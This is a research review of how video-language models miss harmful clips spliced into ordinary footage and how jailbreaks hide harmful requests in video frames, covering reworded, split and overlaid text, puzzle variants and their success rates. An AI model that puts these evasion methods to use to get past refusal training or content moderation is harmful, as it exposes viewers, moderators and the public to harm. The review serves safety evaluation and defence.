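# Jailbreaking video-language models with harmful segments embedded in benign footage

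## How video-language models take in footage and when they refuse

A video-language model is a language model that takes video frames and typed text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call these models VideoLLMs, video LVLMs or video MLLMs. Google's Gemini models and the open models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 can all work this way. People use them to summarise lectures, search long recordings and check uploads. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request that its safety training should make it refuse.

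A video-language model may fail to mention a harmful clip inserted into an otherwise ordinary video. It may also answer a harmful request when part of the request is given as footage, although it would refuse the same request if typed. Both failures depend on how the software turns footage into something a language model can process.

### From footage to tokens

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the usual pipeline in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. A video is a sequence of T frames; at 30 frames per second, a two-minute video has T = 3,600. Processing all of them takes too much memory and computing time, so the software first picks N frames, usually at even intervals, with N far smaller than T. This step is called frame sampling, and the model never receives anything that appears only in the other frames.

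A visual encoder, pretrained on large collections of images with text, then turns each sampled frame into P tokens, the units a language model processes. A text token is a word or part of a word, and a frame token is a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture. Most models then reduce the number of frame tokens by merging neighbouring patches, for example from a 14 × 14 grid (196 tokens) to 7 × 7 (49). Merging tends to lose small details, especially in the corners of the picture.

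Next a projector, typically a small network, maps the remaining visual tokens into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. The software joins them to the L tokens of the user's text, and the language model generates its answer from the combined sequence. The language model therefore receives the video as an ordered list of stills, in a form that resembles text. The order in which the parts are developed matters for refusal. Developers usually take an existing text model that already follows instructions, such as LLaMA, Vicuna or Qwen, and attach the encoder and the projector to it.

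### The token budget

A language model accepts only so many tokens at once, and pictures and text share the allowance:

N·P + L ≤ B

N is the number of sampled frames, P the number of tokens per frame, L the number of text tokens, and B the most tokens the language model can take in one input. If NP + L exceeds B, the software has to sample fewer frames or compress each frame into fewer tokens.

Gemini is a convenient example because Google publishes its token rates. Google's developer documentation page *Video understanding* gives a default rate of one frame per second, with 258 tokens per frame at high resolution or 66 at low, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising actions in video, lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At high resolution, a one-hour cookery class yields 3,600 frames, which use 928,800 tokens. The sound,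 which the inequality above leaves out, uses another 115,200. The total is 1,044,000 tokens, which leaves 4,576 for the question.

If the class runs for three hours, the sound alone takes 345,600 tokens. About 703,000 remain for pictures, enough for some 2,720 frames at 258 tokens each, or 15 frames a minute instead of 60. The alternative is to keep 60 frames a minute and use only 66 tokens for each. Google does this by default, which is why it puts the limit at about three hours of video at low resolution and one hour at high.

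Most experiments use much tighter settings. *NEST* (2026), a study of how models follow the story of a whole film, gave InternVL3.5 a fixed 32 frames per film and the Qwen models 768. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) used two frames per second for most tests, with a ceiling of 2,048 frames, which a video reaches after about 17 minutes. The table converts these settings into frames per minute for a 100-minute film.

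| Model | Setting | Frames sampled | Frames per minute, 100-minute film |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | *NEST* | 32 in all | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | *VideoNet* | 1 per second, at most 256 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | *NEST* | 768 in all | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | 2 per second, at most 2,048 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *VideoNet* | 1 per second | 60 |

The figures in the last column are calculated, and nobody ran all five settings on one film. Still, they vary widely, and the two for Qwen3-VL are quite different. Experimenters choose the frame count as much as developers do, often to save computing time, so a result about what a model misses applies to that model at a particular setting. Many of the models from 2024 and 2025 that Cao and colleagues list take 8, 16 or 32 frames whatever the length of the video. If a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute cookery video, the frames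 are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second shot of a dog in the kitchen can fall between two of them and be missing from the input.

In September 2026 Google released an alternative to fixed sampling in which the model loads parts of a video on demand. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a loop in which the model searches frames, sound and transcript, and can go back over a stretch at a higher frame rate. They announced it for programmers, the Gemini app and YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature. What the model receives now depends on the question, so it can't be calculated with the arithmetic above. If asked about the recipe, the model might never load the minute with the dog in it. Static sampling at one frame per second remains the default for programmers who use Gemini.

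### Where refusal comes from

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests in post-training, a later stage in which they train it on unsafe requests so that it learns to decline them. This is standard practice for text, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini explain in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). A model that also accepts pictures or video typically inherits its refusals from the text model inside it and receives little safety training on those inputs, partly because unsafe images and videos are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences.

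In *SafeVid*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) report a critical lack of safety training data for video, although there is a large public set for still images, SPA-VL, and there are text sets such as BeaverTails. They built a video set of about 350,000 question-and-answer pairs on 12,377 videos. Several models wrote descriptions of each video, GPT-4 merged the descriptions into one, and GPT-4 then wrote the safe answers from that text. After training on these pairs, the open model LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved its average safety score by 42.39% on the basic half of their benchmark and by 39.17% on the half that human annotators had made harder.

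Wang and colleagues claim that the safety a model learns from text and still images does not extend well enough to video, which is the common hypothesis in the field. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced *Video-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of 2,264 video-and-text pairs, similarly suggest that models inherit strong safety from their language models while the visual side stays weakly trained.

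The hypothesis is plausible, but the training result is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. More safety training of any kind might make a model more careful, and the basic test questions were produced in much the same way as the training questions. Researchers also cannot tell much from public datasets about what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic use in private. D'Incà and colleagues found that some safety learning does carry over, at least to images. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals of unsafe text. The same pattern helped to separate unsafe pictures from safe ones after they subtracted an offset that all pictures produce. The strict version of the hypothesis, that nothing transfers, therefore looks wrong. To test the milder version, an experimenter has to present the same content as text, as a still image and as video, and compare how often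 the model refuses.

The same weakness appeared earlier in attacks that used still images. In 2023, FigStep moved harmful requests out of the typed prompt and displayed them as text on a plain white image, a method now known as a typographic attack. MM-SafetyBench, an image benchmark of 5,040 items from the same period, paired requests with related pictures. According to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), the MM-SafetyBench experiments raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to as much as 77%, even with safety-trained language models.

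Newer models still gave harmful answers to both test sets. When Liu and colleagues ran them on three large open models in 2025, FigStep succeeded in 34% to 45% of cases and MM-SafetyBench in 63% to 72%. They warn that these figures are high partly because 30% of FigStep requests and 24% of MM-SafetyBench requests ask for specialised advice, which carries little risk and which models seldom treat as prohibited.

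Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reused some of this material for video in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*. They started from 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench and also borrowed the typographic method. Of the 1,460 requests they kept, 340 concern legal, financial or health advice, so the same caution applies to their averages.

### Two failures and three rates

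Omission is a model's failure to report harmful content that a human viewer plainly sees in the video. The user who asks about the video has done nothing wrong, because someone else inserted the harmful clip. The user might be a parent who reads a summary of a cartoon before letting a child watch it, or a moderator who reviews uploads by reading the model's descriptions. The omission harms the user who trusts the summary and anyone who later watches the video.

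When the model gives a harmful answer, the user is the one with bad intentions and uses the video to get past the model's training. The user may get what they wanted, and the public is harmed.

The two failures also call for different responses. If a parent asks about a cartoon that contains a harmful clip, the model should report the clip, since a refusal alone would tell the parent little. The model should decline a request for forbidden help, regardless of how well it can describe the footage. Fixing one failure may not fix the other. Extra frames may bring a missed clip into the input, but a model that has every relevant frame can still provide the forbidden help.

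Researchers who study harmful answers distinguish harmful queries from benign ones. Suppose, as a harmless example, that developers had forbidden models to teach anyone to bake sourdough. A harmful query states the aim in text, as in "How do I bake sourdough?" A benign query sounds innocent and relies on the footage to show the forbidden part, as in "How do I make what the person in the video is making?" Liu and colleagues wrote both kinds of query for each of their 1,132 videos, so the wording changes while the footage stays the same.

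Three rates recur in the experiments.

- Attack success rate: the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmful test inputs.
- Refusal rate: the number of inputs the model declines divided by the number of test inputs.
- Harmfulness omission rate: the number of videos for which the model says there is no harmful content, divided by the number of videos into which the experimenters inserted some.

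To calculate the attack success rate, researchers usually identify harmful answers with a judge model, a second language model that scores or labels the answers. Kang and colleagues counted an answer only if the judge gave it the top score of 5 out of 5, whereas Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 2.85 on a five-point scale. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable, even if both judges are reliable.

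Studies also define refusal in different ways. D'Incà and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", a method that takes little compute and is repeatable but will miss a refusal in unusual words. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, had a judge model classify every answer as harmful, a refusal, or safe, meaning that it neither refuses nor helps with anything harmful.

Attack success and refusal rates need not add up to 100%, because some answers are safe without being refusals. When Zhang and colleagues gave the open model MiniCPM-V-4.5 harmful videos with benign queries, 55.2% of its answers were harmful, only 2.9% were refusals, and the remaining 42% or so were safe. A low refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how much harmful help a model gives. In test sets that include innocent requests, a high refusal rate may simply mean that the model refuses those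 too.

Cao and colleagues introduced the harmfulness omission rate. They inserted a violent, criminal or pornographic clip into each video, asked each model directly whether the video contained that type of content, and calculated the share of "no" answers. The rate was above 90% in most of their tests. Answering this question should be easier than writing an open summary, because the question names what to look for. But a model that answered "no" to every video would score 100%, so the rate alone cannot show whether a model missed the clip or is generally biased towards "no".

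## Harmful clips inserted into ordinary footage

The omission rates above 90% come from an experiment that Cao and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. They randomly selected 200 ordinary videos from LLaVA-Video-178K, a public dataset often used to evaluate video-language models. They collected ten harmful clips in each of three categories (violence, crime and pornography) from research datasets and public websites. For each test, they paired every ordinary video with a randomly chosen clip from one category, so each rate is based on 200 edited videos but only ten harmful clips.

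The experiments covered five open models, all from 2024: LLaVA-Video-7B, two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT-Video (7 and 32 billion parameters), VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video. Each model answered a direct yes/no question about the clip's category.

### Three placements

In the replacement test, the harmful clip replaced four seconds of the ordinary video at a random point and played at full size. In the corner test, it played in a small window at the bottom right of every frame. In the overlay test, it covered every frame but was half transparent, so both scenes showed at once. Cao and colleagues ruled out single-frame flashes and chose settings at which they judged that a viewer would clearly recognise the clip.

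| Placement | Violence | Crime | Pornography | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, 4 seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Corner picture | 98% | 87% | 76% | 71% to 99% |
| Half-transparent overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% | 76% to 100% |

The middle columns show the harmfulness omission rate averaged over the five models. Results for individual models vary more than these averages. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered "no" for every replacement and overlay video, but it missed only 41% of the pornographic clips shown in the corner of the frame, the lowest rate in the experiment.

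The differences between categories may not mean much. Each clip appeared in about 20 of the 200 videos, so one unusually recognisable clip could shift a rate by ten points. The differences between placements are more informative because the same clips went into all three. On average, the models noticed 24% of the pornographic clips in the corner and none of those that filled the screen for four seconds. The corner picture is much smaller, but it is in every frame the model receives, whereas a four-second clip may be in none of them.

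### How often sampling misses the clip

Cao and colleagues attribute the replacement result mainly to frame sampling. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much sampling can explain.

Suppose the software takes N evenly spaced frames from a video of L seconds, so that they are L/N seconds apart, and someone has inserted a clip of d seconds at a random point. The clip takes up a fraction d/L of the video, so on average N·d/L of the sampled frames fall inside it. If the clip is shorter than the gap between frames, it can't contain two of them. The number of sampled frames inside it is then either 0 or 1, and the average is the same as the probability that it is 1:

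P(the model receives a frame of the clip) ≈ N·d/L, if d < L/N

The formula is approximate because a clip cannot start in the last d seconds and because only some software samples the first and last frames. If the clip is longer than the gap, the model always receives at least one frame of it.

If a two-minute video contains a four-second clip and the model receives 16 sampled frames, the chance that a frame falls within the clip is 16 × 4 / 120, or about 0.53. The exact value is between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on how the software treats the two ends of the video. With 8 frames, the chance would be about 0.27. With 32 frames, the gap between frames is only 3.75 seconds, so the input would include at least one frame from any four-second clip. Two minutes is a reasonable length to assume because Cao and colleagues' example edited videos run from 1:34 to 2:39.

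They also ran a simulation with a 2,000-frame video. They inserted a segment of 1% to 10% of the video's length at a random point, sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 frames, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The results agree with the formula. With 16 frames, a segment shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one sampled frame, and the formula gives a limit of 1/16, or 6.25%. With 32 frames, a segment of 8% appeared in three sampled frames slightly more than half the time. The expected number is 32 × 0.08 = 2.56, so two frames should appear in 44% of cases and three in 56%.

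I would qualify two of their conclusions.

 

In a one-minute video, 16 frames are 3.75 seconds apart, so a four-second clip always appears in at least one. A clip that appears in at most one frame is therefore not necessarily missed. Under the formula, the chance of inclusion halves when the video's length doubles, which is not the exponential growth in risk that the paper describes. The chance still becomes small in long videos. With 32 frames from a one-hour video, a four-second clip has about a 3.6% chance of being included.

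### Clips that the model receives and still omits

Sampling 16 frames from a two-minute video would miss about 47% of the harmful clips, but the five models omitted 97% on average in the replacement test. If those settings held throughout, the models must also have answered "no" for about 94% of the videos in which they received a harmful frame. The settings probably varied, since Cao and colleagues' overview of models lists VideoLLaMA2 at 8 or 16 frames, ShareGPT4Video at 16 and LLaVA-Video at one frame per second. If they ran LLaVA-Video at that rate, it received about four harmful frames per clip and still omitted 95% of the clips.

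They offer two further explanations. Merging neighbouring patches may blur or lose a small picture in the corner, and the language model may give too little weight to the visual tokens compared with the text when it composes its answer. Their main evidence for the second explanation is the overlay, which puts the harmful scene across the full area of every sampled frame. They also found that LLaVA-Video's visual encoder, tested alone, identified more of the harmful videos than the full model did.

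The overlay result shows that sampling is not the only cause. It is weaker evidence about how the model weighs pictures and text, because two moving scenes blended together are an unusual input, and a model may fail to recognise either scene properly. Making the overlay less transparent helped LLaVA-Video-7B and the larger LLaVA-NeXT-Video slightly and made little difference to the other three models.

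At least two of the models did not have a general tendency to answer "no" whatever the video, which would also produce high omission rates. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered "yes" for 59% of the videos with pornography in the corner. For LLaVA-Video-7B, Cao and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner picture in 50 videos, and omission fell below 20% in all three categories once the picture covered a quarter of the frame. Enlarging the picture had little effect on VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video over the narrower range of sizes tested on all five models, so these two may have been answering "no" regardless of the video.

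A follow-up by the same group, *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), makes that unlikely. The group repeated the four-second replacement on three of the original models and three newer ones (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B), using 32 frames and six categories of harm. They compared evenly spaced sampling with three methods that score many candidate frames against a text query and favour those that match. FRAG keeps only the best matches, AKS also spreads its choices over the video, and DKS avoids frames that resemble each other.

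| Model | Evenly spaced | DKS | AKS | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 55% | 38% | 14% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 38% | 27% | 17% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 48% | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.5% | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| Molmo2-8B | – | 42% | 21% | 11% |

The table gives omission rates. The first three figures under "Evenly spaced" come from the original experiment, which used three categories and its own frame counts. In that experiment, ShareGPT4Video picked key frames. The figure for Qwen3-VL-8B comes from a small test in the follow-up. The follow-up also counted misdescribed events as omissions.

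A four-second clip supplies four candidate frames at one frame per second. In the follow-up, evenly spaced sampling kept an average of 0.92 frames out of the four. The formula gives 32 × 4 / 136 = 0.94 for the videos in that test, which lasted about 136 seconds. So nearly every input contained one harmful frame, and Qwen3-VL-8B still usually failed to report it. AKS and FRAG kept between 3.5 and 3.8 of the four frames, and the omission rate fell to between 11% and 39%.

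All six models also judged all 200 unedited videos harmless. Those that flag most of the harmful videos as well are not just answering "no" by default. Most likely, they need several harmful frames among the 32 before they answer "yes", which is a more limited fault than generally ignoring images. This does not explain the overlay result, where every frame was harmful, which is a further reason to suspect that the blended scenes were hard to recognise.

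The improvement in the table is close to a best case because the sampler's query described the harmful clip itself, and a moderator rarely knows in advance what to search for. The follow-up is mainly about an attack that alters the clip so that such samplers skip it. This attack reversed most of the improvement.

### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A model can lean towards one answer without always giving it. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with harmless material in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*. They inserted adverts into longer videos, joined unrelated action clips together, and collected YouTube videos with real sponsored segments. Their yes/no questions included some about things that happen in the video and some about things that appear nowhere in it.

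Depending on the set of videos, LLaVA-Video-7B wrongly denied true facts in 1% to 4% of cases and wrongly affirmed absent ones in 11% to 21%. It leans towards "yes", so its 95% omission rate is less likely to come from a general bias towards "no". Qwen3-VL-8B denied true facts in 20% to 37% of cases and affirmed absent ones in less than 4%, so such a bias may explain part of its 87.5% omission rate. These questions concern ordinary facts, though, and a model might be less likely to confirm that a video contains a crime.

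A much larger model can find a single frame when the task is harmless. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* tested a 235-billion-parameter model by inserting one conspicuous frame into long videos, sampled at one frame per second, and asking a question about that frame. The model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes (1,800 frames) and 99.5% of the time for videos of about two hours. This test differs from those with harmful clips in model size, question and content, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

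### Wrong times and wrong scenes

A model that answers "yes" may still not have identified the clip. For cases that counted as detections, Cao and colleagues asked the model when the harmful content appears, where in the frame it is, and what happens. They print nine examples, three for each placement, and the time range is wrong in all nine. In four, it lies beyond the end of the video. In one of these, the model placed a theft at 59 minutes in a video that lasts 1 minute 52 seconds.

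The model did better on location. It identified the corner in all three corner examples, but it usually described full-frame content as in the centre. Many of its descriptions were wrong. It described the theft as a woman with long blonde hair speaking to someone in a hospital, and an abduction as a person holding a red object beside someone on a couch.

Nine chosen examples cannot show how common such mistakes are, but they suggest that the omission rate understates the problem, since a "yes" counts as a success even if the model identifies the wrong scene as harmful. Cao and colleagues add that the descriptions often match harmless parts of the original video, which the model did not classify as harmful before the insertion. The clip seems to have changed the model's answer without the model linking that answer to the right footage.

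Chew and colleagues found a similar confusion with adverts. In one example, a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson contains a McDonald's advert, and a model answers "yes" when asked whether Tyson is having McDonald's in the video. They call this "bag-of-events" behaviour, meaning that the model registers events without tracking who took part in them. With inserted adverts, LLaVA-Video-7B made this mistake in 37% of cases, compared with 17% for similar questions about things that never appeared. The averages across all 11 models were 26% and 12%.

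The gap between the two rates is evidence that inserted footage influences the answer. Chew and colleagues made this easier than in the experiments with harmful clips by ensuring that, for models that take few frames, at least a quarter of the frames came from the advert. The confusion creates a separate risk for a moderator, because a model might notice an inserted assault and attribute it to the person who presents the rest of the video.

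### What newer models recognise

The experiments with inserted clips measure omission, not compliance with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues tested only open models of modest size in both studies, and the five in the first study date from 2024. In the follow-up, they explain that outsiders cannot inspect or replace the sampling stage of proprietary models. They suspect that these models share the weakness, and cite a setting of 16 frames per video for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At Google's current default of one frame per second, a four-second clip would supply about four frames, which would still be a small share of the frames from a long video.

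Later benchmarks include proprietary models, but they test whole harmful videos rather than short insertions. For *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,379 harmful videos, mostly from existing datasets, YouTube and Bilibili, and wrote three multiple-choice questions for each. One is about harm that is directly visible or audible, one is about the message the clip conveys, and one is about harm that a viewer can understand only with outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a gesture in a particular community. For each video, the 19 models received a transcript and 12 frames chosen at marked visual changes.

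| Respondent | Visible or audible | Message of the clip | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 73.3% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| Random guessing | 24.9% | 24.9% | 25.1% |

The best models of 2026 recognise plainly visible harm almost as well as people do, at least when it is the subject of the video and someone asks about it. The open models of 2024 almost always omitted harmful content, but the tasks are not equivalent. Wu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which include the correct answer among the options, and chose frames at visual changes, which makes a brief event less likely to be missed. All their videos were harmful, so they could not measure false alarms.

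How a benchmark counts harmless videos can also distort its scores. The older SafeWatch benchmark includes harmless videos in its unsafe categories, so a model gets credit in those categories for correctly calling a video safe. *SafeLens* (2026), a study of filters for unsafe video, puts harmless videos in a separate category, so the score for each unsafe category counts only real violations.

Some tests do find that models lean strongly towards reporting nothing wrong. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot abnormal events in surveillance footage without any training for the task. Their alarms were usually right, but they missed most of the events. The footage came in windows of one to three seconds, so the misses cannot be mainly due to long gaps between sampled frames. Instructions that named the type of event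 raised the best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed events and false alarms, from 0.09 to 0.64 on one dataset. Cao and colleagues also named the category in their question, but their models still omitted most of the clips.

Models do much worse when no single part of a video is harmful. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated videos in which every scene is innocent but the sequence conveys something harmful, such as an insulting comparison. In a check with 20 participants, those who watched the full videos judged 96% of the harmful ones harmful, while those who viewed only the separate parts did so for 2.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9% of the harmful videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 20.7% and GPT-5.4 detected 11.2%. With a written safety policy, the rates rose to 44.3%, 38.3% and 14.5%. All three models judged at least 97% of the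 harmless videos correctly with or without the policy.

The scoring was stricter than in a yes/no test, because a judge model had to accept the reasoning as well as the verdict. The use of synthetic videos probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since on 128 real videos from social media, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 33% without the policy and 35% with it. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points in the three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way. But after they trained versions of Qwen3.5 on examples with explanations, detection rose by more than 60 points in the strongest ones, without more false alarms. For this kind of harm, the difficulty is combining scenes that the model has already received, whereas a four-second clip may never reach the model.

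*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared four models' labels with those of native speakers on 300 ordinary TikTok videos from France, Italy and Sweden. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.42, when given eight frames, the caption and a transcript. Uploading the full video gave 0.38, and text alone gave 0.17. The paper's definition of harm includes gambling and sexually suggestive content, which people may reasonably judge differently, so a low kappa does not mean that the model missed obvious violence.

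Saffari and Pierri then ran Gemini on a larger sample and compared full video uploads with eight-frame inputs on 5,108 videos. With full uploads, the model flagged more videos as harmful, by 3 to 12 percentage points depending on the country and the age given for the account. Nobody labelled this sample by hand, so the extra flags could be harm that the eight frames missed or false alarms. Google's safety filters blocked about 1.1% of the requests. Saffari and Pierri warn that the refusals undercount the most explicit material, because a blocked video receives no label.

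## Harmful instructions written across the frames of a video

A user can write a harmful request into the frames of a video and type only a benign query that refers to it. The typed text then contains nothing to refuse, and the model has to read the request in the frames before it can comply or decline.

### Four ways to show a request

If sourdough baking were again the forbidden subject, a user could put the question into a video in four ways.

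| Form | On screen | What the model must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text in every frame | "How do I bake sourdough bread at home?" throughout | Read any one frame | The model reads text poorly |
| Reworded text | The same question, phrased differently in each frame | Read several frames and see that they ask one thing | The model describes the frames and does not answer them |
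| Text over footage | The question as a subtitle on a clip of a park | Read letters against a moving background | The letters are too faint or too small |
| Split text | "How do I", then "bake sourdough", then "bread at home?" | Read every piece, remember the order and join them | Sampling skips a piece, or the model fails to join them |

In the first three forms, every frame can contain the whole request, so frame sampling hardly matters. When the request is split across frames, sampling can miss parts of it. If each of the three pieces is on screen for one second, a model that takes one frame per second receives all of them. A model that takes 16 frames from a two-minute video receives one piece at most, and a piece such as "bread at home?" is harmless on its own. Most of the experiments below avoided this problem because they used videos of about five seconds.

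All four forms fail if the model cannot read the request. *MME-VideoOCR* (2025), a benchmark of how well models read text in videos, includes a task in which the relevant text is spread over several frames. Most models scored below 60% on it. These scores probably understate how often models could read a split request, because the benchmark's text is often noisy and appears in different shots, while an attacker can make the text easy to read. The protection that comes from poor reading disappears as models improve.

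### VideoJail and its puzzle variant

*VideoJail*, a workshop paper by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes the first attack designed for video, which produced some of the highest success rates. They used a video-generation model to turn pictures with harmful content into videos, and added text prompts that directed the target model's attention to the request inside. They report average attack success rates of 96.5% on LLaVA-Video and 96.0% on Qwen2-VL, both open models. Some proprietary models detect harmful pictures, so for these the group cut the content into pieces that the model had to reassemble. This variant, which later papers call VideoJail-Pro, succeeded in 92.1% of cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

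VideoJail-Pro did much worse when another group tested it. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Wang, He and colleagues measured an average success rate of 13.4% across five models. The rate was 0.3% on VideoLLaMA2-7B and 2.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B, but between 20% and 23% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the poor results to some models being too weak at solving puzzles to recover the request.

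A benchmark of 23 models supports this. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each model a safety score out of 100, which averages its refusal rate with two automatic ratings of its answers. GPT-4o scored 92.1 against the original VideoJail and 54.7 against the puzzle variant, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 91.3 and 51.0. Small open models tended to score higher against the puzzle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scored 43.0 against the original and 64.8 against the puzzle. Like the proprietary models, two open models with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision, scored lower against the puzzle, though only slightly. This suggests that whether the puzzle lowers a model's score depends on how capable the model is, not on whether it is proprietary.

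Puzzle-solving can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94.1 against the puzzle variant, and it is unlikely to be worse at puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter open model. The supplement to *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026) prints one answer to a VideoJail-Pro video, in which GPT-4.1-nano works out what the scrambled text asks for and declines. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that the model never understood the request, or that it understood and refused. The second is much more reassuring, because the model would still be safe if it got better at reading scrambled text.

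All four people who wrote VideoJail also worked on the 23-model benchmark, so the CVPR comparison is the more independent test. But the two groups used different models, and Wang, He and colleagues cut answers off at 200 tokens, so the gap between 92% and 13% does not show that the original figure was wrong.

The original VideoJail has also had mixed results since 2025. *TempJail* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two samples of 50 requests and counted an attempt as successful if any of five answers was harmful. It succeeded in 4% of cases on GPT-5 in both samples, in 50% and 60% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 64% and 86% on Qwen3-VL-Plus. Its success rates above 90% on two open models from 2024 were therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on newer proprietary models.

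### Rewording the request from frame to frame

Wang, He and colleagues mainly wanted to test their own attack, in which each frame shows the whole request in different words. They drew 2,000 requests in 16 policy areas from JailBreakV-28K, a public set of harmful requests, and gave the two proprietary models a subset of 160. Each video had four frames. For comparison, they made repeated-frame videos, which show the same typographic image in every frame. The table gives attack success rates.

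| Model | One repeated frame | Reworded frames | VideoJail-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 36.0% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.1% | 44.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.4% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28.1% | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6% | 30.0% | 23.1% |
| Average | 28.6% | 36.4% | 13.4% |

Rewording raised the rate for every model, but by very different amounts. The increase was one point for VideoLLaMA2-7B and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-4.1-nano, the difference amounts to nine requests out of 160, which could easily be chance. (A single still image averaged 25.9%, slightly less than the repeated frame.)

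Success rates also varied widely by type of request. On Qwen2-VL-7B, rewording raised success from 69% to 91% for requests about malware and from 68% to 83% for illegal activity. For health advice, the rate fell from 23% to 8%. Like the older image test sets, this one includes low-risk requests for advice, and the judge model labels answers to these as harmful less often. The overall figure of 36% therefore understates how often the models helped with the requests most people would worry about.

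An ablation, a test that changes or removes one part of a method at a time, gives some idea of where the gain comes from. On Qwen2.5-VL, the repeated frame succeeded in 25.0% of cases, randomly chosen rewordings in 35.6%, and rewordings chosen for their resemblance to safe inputs in 38.8%. These percentages are consistent with the smaller set of 160 requests, where the difference between the last two is five requests. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the text rather than from how the rewordings were chosen. But Wang, He and colleagues also wrote a typed prompt specifically for the reworded videos, and no ablation isolates its effect.

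The choice of judge model matters even more. The main results use Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. By its labels, rewording added 10.0 points on Qwen2-VL and 7.7 on Qwen2.5-VL. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, all the rates were higher, but the gains from rewording fell to 3.7 and 1.9 points.

Two later studies make it more likely that rewording has a real effect on average. In *Scene Jail*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same two methods on eight models. Rewording raised the average from 43.8% to 62.4% on HADES (750 requests) and from 35.5% to 41.6% on SafeBench (500 requests). Zhou and colleagues found increases of about six points on both of their samples.

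Rewording does not raise the attack's success rate on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues found that it lowered success on HADES from 78% to 57%, whereas Wang, He and colleagues had measured an increase on the same model. Rewording seems to help the attacker somewhat, but which models it affects most depends on the requests and the set-up.

### Requests written over natural footage

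The videos described so far contained only text. Wang, He and colleagues also laid their reworded requests over randomly chosen clips from MSVD, a public dataset of ordinary short videos, and varied the opacity of the letters. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to placing a harmful request inside benign footage.

| Opacity of the text | Attack success rate, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|
| 0% (no text) | 0.0% |
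| 20% | 31.9% |
| 40% | 33.1% |
| 60% | 33.8% |
| 80% | 35.6% |
| 100% | 38.8% |

In the first row, the control, the video had no visible text, and the typed prompt and footage never produced a harmful answer, so the request written in the video accounts for all the successes. Making the letters much fainter reduced success by only seven percentage points, or about 11 requests if this test also used the set of 160.

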